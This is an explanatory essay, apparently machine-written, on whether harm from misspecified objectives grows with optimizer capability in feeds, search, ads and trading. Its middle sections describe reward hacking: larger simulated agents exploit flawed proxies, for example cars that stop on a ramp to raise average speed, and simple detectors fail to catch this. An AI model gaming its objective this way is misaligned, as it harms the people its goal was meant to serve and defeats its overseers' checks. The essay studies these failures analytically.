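# Did the harm from misspecified objectives grow with capability in trading, search, advertising and feed algorithms?

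## What counts as a misspecified objective, and what would it mean for its harm to grow?

An optimizer is a system that chooses among many options in order to raise a score. Before large language models, the most powerful optimizers in everyday use were commercial programs that traded securities, ranked search results, placed advertisements and ordered the posts in social media feeds. Designers could not directly measure what people wanted from these systems, so they used a proxy, a measurable score such as clicks or trading profit, and hoped that raising it would also serve the intended goal. Misspecification is a gap between the proxy and the intended goal that lets a system do harm while working exactly as designed.

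Different people can have different goals for the same system. A feed's operator may want people to keep coming back, its users may want to spend their evening well, and the public may want voters to know roughly what is true. One proxy can serve the operator well and fail everyone else, so calling an objective misspecified means little without saying whose goal the system missed.

AI safety researchers commonly predict that the harm from such a gap grows as the optimizer gets better at raising its score. Lerman (2026) applies this idea to social media in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, arguing that if a feed predicts the wrong thing, predicting it more accurately will not close the gap and may widen it faster. The paper offers a framework but does not measure the effect. The commercial optimizers have a long enough record to check the prediction,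 though "the harm grew" can mean several different things.

### A feed that ranks by clicks

Suppose a feed has two links to place. A model predicts that 4% of readers will click the first, which has a plain headline, and 8% will click the second, whose headline leaves out the key fact. A feed that ranks by predicted clicks is working as designed when it puts the second link on top. The link gets more clicks there, and publishers notice and write more headlines like it.

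Facebook ran into roughly this problem. Two of its employees explained that posts with click-bait headlines drew many clicks and so rose in the feed (El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*). Yet when Facebook surveyed people, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide, before clicking, whether to read the article. Here the optimizer is the ranking system, the proxy is clicks, and the intended goal is what the user wants, a feed of things worth reading. Facebook changed the proxy to take account of whether people spent time reading after a click or came straight back, and of how many clickers went on to like, comment or share. Two years later, Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) reported that the change had helped but that publishers were still relying on such headlines.

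YouTube had already faced a similar problem. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), it admitted that it chose recommendations by the number of clicks, and likened this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. It switched to watch time, the minutes people spend on a video. In a later account of its recommendations, YouTube said that views immediately dropped by 20%. Some creators made their videos longer because they thought this would help them, though YouTube told them it might not. Watch time also counts the hours people spend on random videos late at night and regret, so YouTube added surveys that ask viewers to rate what they watched. Even a perfect satisfaction score would leave out the public's goal, and YouTube concedes that somebody can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

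All this makes the intended goal hard to measure, and asking users does not settle it. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had listed. But the full list of interests overlapped poorly with the set of most-clicked categories, with an average score of 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The mismatch alone does not show whether stated interests or clicks are the better guide to what a reader wants. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that people also have preferences about their own preferences, which clicks do not reveal. For example, a person may reliably click on celebrity gossip but wish they were not someone who does.

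The general principle behind these cases is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s about monetary policy: a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to a paper by Goodhart in the volumes from its July 1975 conference in Sydney. According to a University of Cambridge page on the law, one reason for the breakdown is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. Publishers can devise new types of headline just as easily. The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes.

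Goodhart's law describes a weaker tendency than its usual wording suggests. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in simulations of small artificial environments, pushing harder on a flawed proxy eventually hurt the true goal in 19.3% of experiments. Clicks can for a long time remain a decent guide to what people want to read.

### Four kinds of optimizer

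Trading programs choose what to buy or sell, when, at what price and on which exchange. The score is usually profit or, for a program carrying out a client's order, how the price it gets compares with a benchmark. For the trading firm, profit is very nearly the goal. The score falls short mainly for the public, which wants orderly markets, because no single firm's profit reflects how orderly markets are. The firm's own risk controls check the orders. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have controls for erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above preset credit and capital limits, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. An order can pass all of those checks and still destabilize prices for everyone else.

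Search engines choose which pages to list for a query and rank them by a score that estimates relevance. Engineers build the score from signals such as the words on a page, the links pointing to it and the clicks it receives. Human raters working for the operator check samples of the results, and users check them indirectly by searching again when the first page is useless. The search term also constrains the results fairly tightly, whereas a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, as Arvind Narayanan (2023) notes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Website owners have money at stake in the ranking, so they have good reason to study the score.

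Advertising systems choose which ad fills each slot. They commonly score ads by expected revenue, such as the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. Advertisers check the results against their sales, and the platform's reviewers check ads against its rules, but the person looking at the ad has little say. Narayanan uses this to explain the pictures of earwax and toenail fungus that appear beside news articles. So few people click on any ad that the system counts a disgusting one as a success if 0.1% click on it, perhaps out of morbid curiosity. The score leaves out everyone the ad disgusts, and both the host website and its readers suffer.

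Feeds choose which posts a person sees and in what order. Their score is engagement, which covers momentary actions such as liking, commenting, sharing or continuing to watch. Narayanan explains that operators settled on engagement because every post shown yields immediate feedback, while nobody can trace whether placing one post higher will keep a user around next year. A typical feed narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each, sorts them by that prediction, then adjusts the order for variety. Operators check the result with surveys and A/B tests, which give a random subset of users a changed version and compare them with everyone else. YouTube also employs human evaluators who judge whether videos are misleading or potentially harmful.

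### Faults, misuse and accepted trade-offs

News coverage and incident databases tend to group misspecification with software faults, misuse by outsiders, and harms that an operator has knowingly accepted. These four problems need different remedies, and only misspecification is directly relevant to whether a stronger optimizer does more harm when it pursues the wrong objective.

Software faults are the easiest cause of harm to separate from misspecified objectives. If the harm would not have occurred had the code run as designed, the cause was a fault. In the textbook example, a defective order router at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, sent more than 4 million orders in 2012 while trying to fill 212, according to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013). For six months, a fault in Facebook's feed ranking promoted posts that should have been demoted, including misinformation, and raised their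 views by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report described by Carpenter (2022) in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. Engineers estimated that the failure exposed up to half of all News Feed views to such risks (The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*). Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect, but gave no data. To a user, this fault looks just like a feed that promotes misinformation because misinformation gets clicks, but it provides very little evidence about engagement as a proxy.

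Harm counts as misuse if it would disappear once the code ran as designed and outsiders stopped deliberately turning the system against its purpose. Harm from a fraudster who buys ads for a fake investment scheme is misuse by this test. Click-bait publishers are a harder case because they are also outsiders who know what they are doing, but they only supply what the score rewards, so it seems fairer to blame the score. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) draws a similar line for car safety. It covers hazards that arise because the specification of a function was insufficient, and it excludes faults, cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, but it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. By the same reasoning, gaming that any competent designer could have predicted counts as a weakness of the ranking.

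A harm is an accepted trade-off when the code runs as designed and the operator, having seen the harm, keeps the design anyway. Narayanan reconstructs a case from early 2021 from leaked documents. Facebook surveyed users and trained models to predict which posts they would call "bad for the world". Posts with wide reach were more likely to fall into that class. The first successful model suppressed objectionable posts, but people then opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. The company had seen the harm from the posts this version let through, and chose to let others bear it. Operators sometimes make the opposite choice, as YouTube did when it knowingly accepted its 20% loss of views in exchange for recommendations that it thought served viewers better.

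Many cases are mixed, and they change category as people learn about the problem. Clickbait on Facebook began as misspecification with some opportunism by publishers. After 2014 the company knew about it, so what remained was partly a problem it could not solve and partly one it had decided not to put more resources into solving. Telling the two apart requires internal documents, most of which are not public.

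Incident databases don't sort cases this way either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey, explains that their classification schemes divide cases either by why a failure happened or by what harm it did. The categories of cause don't match the distinctions needed here. The codebook in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which covers 9,001 incidents, groups harm from errors, bias and design together as harm within the system's intended purpose, so a crashed router and a misspecified score would be classified together. Under a rule in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), developers are to blame when they deliberately designed a trait that workers did not want, which merges misspecification with accepted trade-offs. In one incident discussed in *Whose Risks Count?*, changes to Google's search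 algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. This is clearly external harm, meaning harm to people other than the system's operator, but the traffic figures alone are equally consistent with a fault, a score that gives no weight to a free press, and a harm Google foresaw. Counting incidents alone therefore will not show whether misspecification got worse.

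### Capability, pressure and reach

Capability is how well a system can raise its proxy. It depends on the accuracy of the system's predictions, the data behind them, its speed and the range of actions open to it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) measures something close to this at Netflix by comparing engagement under the company's recommender with engagement under reasonable alternatives. The comparison shows how much engagement the recommender adds, but not whether viewers are better off.

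Optimization pressure is how hard the operator pushes the proxy in practice. An operator with an excellent prediction model can use it to fill the whole feed, or only every other slot, with the newest posts in between. The first option applies more pressure with the same capability. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI research agents, where two systems can share a scoring component but differ in how aggressively they search against it. Pressure also depends on how much there is to choose from. Narayanan reports that, by Instagram's own figures, users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, so the order mattered much more than it would have if they had scrolled through everything.

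Reach is how many people, decisions or dollars the system touches, and it is the quantity most likely to mislead. For example, a feed might produce a million rankings a day, one in a thousand of which tricks somebody into wasting a minute. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any of the four kinds of system.

| Situation | Rankings per day | Rankings that waste a minute | Minutes wasted per day | Minutes wasted per 1,000 rankings |
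| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Same quality, ten times the reach | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Same reach, worse rankings | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Better rankings, twenty times the reach | 20 million | 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

Total harm rises tenfold in each of the last three rows, but the optimizer does more damage per action only in the row with worse rankings. In the last row, it does less damage per action. Total harm alone therefore doesn't show whether the optimizer got worse. Companies tend to prefer the rate. YouTube, for instance, aims to keep recommended views of "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking its rules, below 0.5% of all views. If total views doubled and that share held steady, borderline views would double too.

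A regulator worried about the public's losses needs the total harm, while someone asking whether better optimization makes each decision worse needs the rate per decision. Greater capability can also increase reach, because a feed that gets better at holding attention attracts more use, so part of the growth in reach may be an effect of the optimizer. Some harms have no sensible rate per decision. A market crash or the slow decline of local newspapers comes from very many decisions that are each harmless alone, so severity (the size of the harm) makes sense only as a total or per event.

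### Three ways to compare

Following one system over time is the most natural way to look for growing harm. The comparison can cover years, long enough for publishers, advertisers and rival traders to adapt. It can show whether harm rose or fell as capability improved, but it can't easily show that capability was the reason. Over the same years the audience and content change, and the operator patches the proxy, as Facebook and YouTube both did with clicks. If click-bait declines after such a patch, the reason may be the better proxy rather than a better optimizer. Measurement changes too, since by 2020 a whole team may be counting a harm that nobody looked for in 2010.

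Comparing one system with its optimizer on and off gives much better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign some users to the ranked feed and others to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their outcomes comes from the ranking. But users also affect one another. On the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, people in the treated group share videos with people in the untreated group, and *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) finds that this biases estimates of the effect downward. On LinkedIn, a new ranking changes what viewers see, which affects the people who post, and they may be in either group (*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026)). These experiments may also miss harm to a whole society. Narayanan points out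 that if a feed damages a democracy, it damages it for both groups, so even an experiment lasting years would find little difference between them.

Short experiments can also miss slow effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a two-month field experiment in which the algorithm kept learning from users' reactions, which could reverse the effect the researchers intended. Platforms run far more experiments than outsiders do, but *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes those tests as typically undisclosed and impossible to reproduce. Switching an optimizer off shows only whether it does harm compared with having none. Learning whether a stronger optimizer does more harm than a weaker one requires testing at least two strengths, which experimenters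 seldom do, so disclosure alone would not settle the question.

Comparing different systems provides variation that no single company could produce. Trading programs act in fractions of a second, while feeds affect people over months. Some operators have a regulator checking their orders, and others mainly check themselves. If sudden, large losses occur only where systems act faster than people can intervene, speed is a more likely cause than capability. But the systems differ in many other ways too. According to Narayanan, users engage with a little over 5% of the posts that TikTok recommends, against less than 1% on most platforms. That gap could reflect stronger optimization, shorter videos, or an interface that requires only a swipe. A difference in harm between TikTok and Facebook could come from any of these, so comparing systems is better for suggesting explanations, and for ruling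 out those that fit only one industry, than for proving that capability caused the harm.

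## Why might a stronger optimizer do more harm, and when would it do less?

The usual argument that harm grows with capability is statistical. An option can score high because it is good or because the score overrates it, and an optimizer that searches harder finds more options of both kinds. Whether people end up worse off depends mostly on how the score's errors are distributed and on what the score leaves out.

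### Choosing the best of many posts

Suppose a feed algorithm picks one post to show. Each post has a true value to the reader, but the algorithm can measure only a proxy, which equals the true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A post picked at random is therefore worth 0 on average.

If the feed picks the highest-scoring of 10 posts, that post's expected score is about 2.18. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the post is worth about 1.09 to the reader. If the feed picks from 1,000 posts, the expected score is about 4.58 and the expected value is about 2.29. The gap between score and value also grows from 1.09 to 2.29, so an operator who treats the score as the value overestimates the post by more, but the reader still gets a better post.

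A feed can also harm people who never use it, such as the target of a rumor it promotes. Suppose that this harm has a correlation of 0.3 with the proxy. The top-scoring post of 10 is expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations above average on the proxy, so its expected harm is 0.3 times that, or about 0.46 standard deviations above average. For the top-scoring post of 1,000, the expected harm is about 0.97 standard deviations above average.

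In this model, value and harm both rise in proportion to how far the winning score stands above the average, so the reader always gains about 2.4 units of value for each unit of harm to others. If a unit of harm counts for less than 2.4 units of value, searching harder always helps. If it counts for more, the feed was already doing net damage with 10 posts, and searching harder makes that worse. Greater capability therefore never turns a beneficial system into a harmful one. Harm also grows slowly, since a search a hundred times larger only about doubles it.

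A better proxy increases value without extra searching. Halving the typical size of its error raises the value of the best of 10 from 1.09 to about 1.38. But if the proxy's correlation with harm to outsiders stays at 0.3, the harm to them does not change.

Real errors are seldom independent of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this. Call the variance of the true value a, the variance of the error b and the covariance between them c. At a high proxy score m, the expected true value is then about m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives half the score, as in the example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value varies more than error, which keeps the fraction positive, but without that assumption it can turn negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected value to the reader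 by a quarter of a point, and the harm begins with the first bit of optimization. Click-bait could work like this, because leaving out the key fact makes a headline both less useful and more clickable.

### When a few errors are enormous

Extreme errors are very rare when errors follow a bell curve. But many real quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

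Suppose one post in 1,000 has a freak error in its score, perhaps because somebody bought it fake clicks. These errors vary widely in size, but all are far larger than any ordinary score. If a pool contains any such posts, one of them gets the top score, and its expected value to the reader is 0. A pool of 10 posts will almost never contain one, while a pool of 1,000 will contain at least one 63% of the time.

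| Posts searched | True value, normal errors | Harm to outsiders, normal errors | True value, with freak errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.16 | 0.00 |

When there are rare, very large errors, searching harder helps at first and then wipes out the whole gain. An operator who tested the feed on pools of 10 and 100 items would have seen only improvement.

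*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It models optimization as accepting only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the accepted options falls back to that of an option picked at random, because a very high score is then most likely due to a single extreme error. If the error instead has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit, expected value rises without limit as the threshold does.

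"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first outcome, because the user ends up no better or worse off than with no optimizer. The optimizer does harm only if something else goes wrong, such as damage to outsiders or a link between error and value.

Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues point out that a proxy can have such errors and be right on average, yet err only on options of middling value. Nearly all the top scores then go to those options, however hard the system searches.

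El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective an optimizer can safely be when its proxy's errors have very heavy tails. They find that even if the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top 14% can be counterproductive. Picking the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. Engagement metrics are unlikely to come close to that, and a feed that shows 20 of 500 candidate posts already keeps only 4%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which the largest errors fall on the worst options, so that the goal gets worse without limit.

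El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper includes a toy recommender whose user comes to like whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, which was the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while the best one available scored 56,539. They do not offer this as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows how a test that leaves out a system's effect on its users can select a very bad system.

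In this analysis, whether a stronger optimizer does more harm depends on whether the errors in real proxies have heavy tails. There is little evidence on that, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list it as a question for future work. Capping extreme scores is one remedy, but it can create a new misspecification. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

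### Proxies that leave something out

So far the proxy has been a noisy measure of the right thing, but often a proxy leaves out part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a model in which a designer cares about several attributes of the world and an optimizer's score covers only some of them.

One of their examples is a content recommender. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The score covers only revenue and quality. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The optimizer raises the first two at the expense of the others. When all four reach 5, the total is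 20, the highest possible. The score can still rise, so the optimizer continues until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

Their main theorem generalizes this. If a fixed proxy omits at least one attribute, optimizing it to the end pushes the designer's overall utility below any level one cares to name. The theorem needs several assumptions:

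- The proxy never changes.
- Optimization continues until the proxy gets as high as it can go.
- Attributes compete for limited resources, and moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute are one way to meet this condition.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

Real platforms clearly violate the first assumption. Facebook and YouTube changed their proxies after clicks proved to be a poor one, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell observe that people constantly revise objectives. Platforms mostly violate the second as well, because a feed can choose only among posts people have written, and operators add variety and demote some posts. The resource assumption seems realistic, since attention and screen space are limited.

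Whether the last assumption holds depends on who is harmed. A feed can make its users only so miserable before they close the app and engagement falls. People who don't use the feed can't lower its engagement by leaving. The theorem is therefore a better guide to external harm, especially harm that nobody at the company measures, than to harm to users.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze a designer who can revise the proxy. If the optimizer may waste resources, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case. If it wastes nothing, the designer can include in the proxy whichever attributes currently matter most, run the optimizer briefly, then choose again. Every round leaves the designer better off, as long as the system does not change the world too quickly for people to react. A feed that takes months to change people's habits may meet that condition, but a program that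 trades in fractions of a second does not. The procedure also protects only what the designer cares about, so an operator indifferent to outsiders could follow it perfectly and still harm them.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider much more capable systems. They conclude that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes tends to produce a catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. They compare such behavior to that of a robot with an untrained controller, which falls over and does neither good nor harm. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and yields valuable results. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well by a route its designers did not want, have been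 benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective.

### Where the true goal turns down

The freak errors and the neglected attributes both make performance on the true goal rise for a while and then fall. Karwowski and colleagues saw such a fall in 19.3% of their experiments and use geometry to explain the turning point.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" describes an agent's behavior by how often it takes each action in each situation, so every possible behavior is a point in a space. The true goal and the proxy are each a direction in that space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. But the space has flat walls, because an agent cannot do everything at once. When the optimizer hits a wall, it slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lead away from the true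 goal. For example, a feed with empty slots can add both popular and worthwhile posts, but once the slots are full, adding more of one kind means removing some of the other.

The optimizer changes direction at each new wall, and each change can make the true reward fall, so a fall becomes more likely as optimization continues. It is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small. Karwowski and colleagues made their proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, so that figure applies to random mistakes, and engineers' mistakes could be better or worse.

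A designer can use the same geometry to decide when to stop optimizing. Given a correct upper limit on the angle, the stopping rule prevented a fall in every experiment. But it gave up 10–44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as further optimization might set back any goal consistent with that limit. A company in a competitive market would need to be very worried about the harm to accept that loss.

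### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These models cover several distinct problems, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into four types.

In the **regressional** case, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, as in the first example with posts. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, since no proxy is exact, but usually the results are just less good than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and gets tall players who are decent on average but not the best available.

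In the **extremal** variant, optimization pushes the system into conditions unlike those in which the designers checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that measures wind speed accurately until the wind exceeds what it was built for, after which its readings no longer track the damage the wind does. *Embedded Agency* adds that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change comes sharply as the system scales up.

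In the causal case, acting on the proxy changes how it relates to the goal. Measured wind speed is a good guide to where to build a windmill, but building many windmills slows the wind. A teacher who drills students in test-taking raises their scores without teaching them much else. Moderate interventions can work better than extreme ones in such cases.

A failure is **adversarial** when other people, with goals of their own, respond to the proxy. According to the traditional story, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Publishers do much the same when they write headlines to suit a feed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the term to a language model that manipulates its own proxy, though the models of the time were too weak to do this.

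The variants should respond differently to capability. Regressional error grows smoothly with the strength of the search, while extremal failure can appear suddenly. Adversarial failure probably depends more on reach than on capability, because people have little reason to game a ranking that nobody sees. A very capable search engine with few users could have less trouble with spam than a mediocre one with many. Adversarial failure is therefore the hardest type to attribute to capability, though it may account for much of what goes wrong in commercial systems.

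### Making simulated agents stronger

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt directly tested whether harm from misspecified objectives grows with capability. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. They built nine flawed proxies for the true goal across four simulated environments, trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the agents on the true goal. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest.

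In the traffic environment, the agent controls some of the cars on a road and should keep commutes short and driving smooth. In the pandemic environment, it sets the level of social distancing, balancing health, economic and political effects. In the third environment, it flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and in the last, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger models do worse on the true goal? |
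| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes, sharply |
| Pandemic | Penalizes health costs too little | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political costs | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
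| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, it fell sharply at some model size as the agent switched to a different kind of behavior, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

The clearest example is a highway merge, where cars on a ramp need to join a busy highway and the proxy rewards the average speed of all the cars. Small models learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger models learn to stop on the ramp and never merge. Average speed rises because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but average commute time, the true goal, gets much worse because the people on the ramp are stuck. The small models had the same objective and behaved better only because they hadn't found this loophole.

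In Riverraid, by contrast, larger models did better on the true goal when trained on one misspecified proxy. The true goal was the game's ordinary score, which players usually raise by destroying enemies, but the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger models steered more skillfully, so they survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The proxy looked badly wrong, but it mostly required the same skill as the true goal. Some agents still exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

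Other kinds of capability mattered besides model size. When the Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger models did no worse, but longer training first helped the true goal and then hurt it. In traffic, more precise control of the cars lowered the true reward but left the proxy score about the same. More testing for infection in the pandemic environment had a similar but smaller effect, and an operator watching the proxy would not have noticed the harm in either case.

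Checking beforehand that the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have helped much, because the correlation was positive in most cases, including several that went wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which reuses the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, also reports that the proxies correlate with the true reward under ordinary behavior, but that the correlation breaks down once an agent optimizes them. Pan and colleagues also tested three simple detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted model. Each performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one task.

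These results come from simulations published in 2022, and the researchers chose the flawed proxies by hand, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Two of the five also depend on a debatable choice of true goal. The larger insulin models reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and they count as worse only because they used more insulin and the true goal was low cost. The larger pandemic models kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, and scored worse because early restrictions are unpopular. Some people would call both successes. The traffic cases are harder to dispute. In more recent work on language models, *SpecBench* (2026) and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both find less reward hacking in stronger or larger models, but still some in all of them.

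### Predictions for the historical record

Theory therefore does not give a single answer, but it does suggest three patterns to look for in trading, search, advertising and feeds.

The first is steady growth. If harm to outsiders correlates with the proxy and the operator doesn't change the proxy, harm per decision should rise a little each time prediction improves or the pool grows. These increases should get smaller over time. They could be hard to see in any single year, and growth in reach could easily hide them.

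If harm rose suddenly past some level of capability, a system would work well for years, then abruptly get worse soon after it became faster or gained new options. The code would have to be running as designed, and earlier tests would have given little warning.

Harm might also not grow. This should happen where scoring well on the proxy takes the same skill as achieving the goal, as in Riverraid, or where operators repair the proxy faster than the optimizer exploits it. In the second case, harm should fall after operators change the proxy, and it should fall most where they can see the harm and have a reason to fix it. The same system could then get steadily better for its users while getting worse for everyone else.

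## Did faster and smarter trading programs cause worse market failures?

Computer programs have traded on US markets, and been involved in market breakdowns, since at least the 1980s. Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, argue that the technology has made such breakdowns worse. In their version of Murphy's law, whatever can go wrong will go wrong "faster and bigger when computers are involved". Cheap computing lets firms trade more at lower cost, so competition forces everyone to adopt it. It also connects firms more closely, so trouble at one spreads to others. Regulation changes slowly, and the main US law on exchanges dates from 1934. Kirilenko and Lo also credit algorithmic trading with large savings for investors.

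A market breakdown can be faster without being bigger, and a bug unrelated to the program's objective can make it both faster and bigger. Each event therefore needs to be checked for speed, size and cause.

### October 1987: portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was a strategy for limiting an investor's losses when stocks fell. Computer models calculated what share of a portfolio to hold in stocks at each price level, and lowered that share as prices dropped (Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). Suppose a model sets the share at 60% now and 50% after a 10% fall in stock prices. A $100 million fund starts with $60 million in stocks. After the fall, it has $54 million in stocks and $94 million in total. Its new target is $47 million in stocks, so it has to sell $7 million. A hundred such funds would have to sell $700 million into a falling market, and their sales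 would push prices down further.

The theory behind the models was sophisticated for its time, but the trading was slow because insurers ran the models only periodically and then traded in batches. They mostly sold stock index futures, contracts that track the value of an index, because these were cheaper to trade than the stocks themselves.

By Friday, October 16, the S&P 500 index of large US companies had fallen more than 9% in a week, and the insurers still had to sell more under their models. Some other institutions guessed this and wanted to sell first. On Monday the index fell about 20% and the futures 29%. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) calls it by far the biggest one-day price drop in US stock market history. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of the futures sales that did not come from market makers, the traders who offer to buy and sell at quoted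 prices. The New York Stock Exchange was reporting trades more than an hour late, so investors did not know whether their orders had gone through. Prices rebounded on Tuesday after the Federal Reserve promised to supply liquidity, but the index did not regain its August peak until 1989.

Regulators disagreed about how much to blame the programs. The SEC thought that portfolio insurance had concentrated and sped up the selling and scared off buyers who could not tell how much more was coming. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, accepted that the insurers had added a lot of selling but denied that this explained the size of the crash. The acting chairman of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, said that the trading data did not fit the theory of a downward spiral. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) described the spiral as still perhaps the most widely held explanation. But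 many investors told Shiller just after the crash that they had been reacting to falling prices more than to any news, and selling because prices are falling can produce a spiral without any program.

To the extent that the insurers caused the crash, they did so through misspecification. Their programs ran as designed, but each model was built to protect one investor and left out the effect of many investors selling at once. This problem was not hard to foresee. Carlson notes that a week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

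### August 2007: too many similar funds

In the week of August 6, 2007, some of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds suffered record losses. These funds bought stocks that their models favored and bet equally against others, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly have affected them. The market also barely moved on the first two days of heavy losses. The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Every day, it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, which makes money if prices partly reverse.

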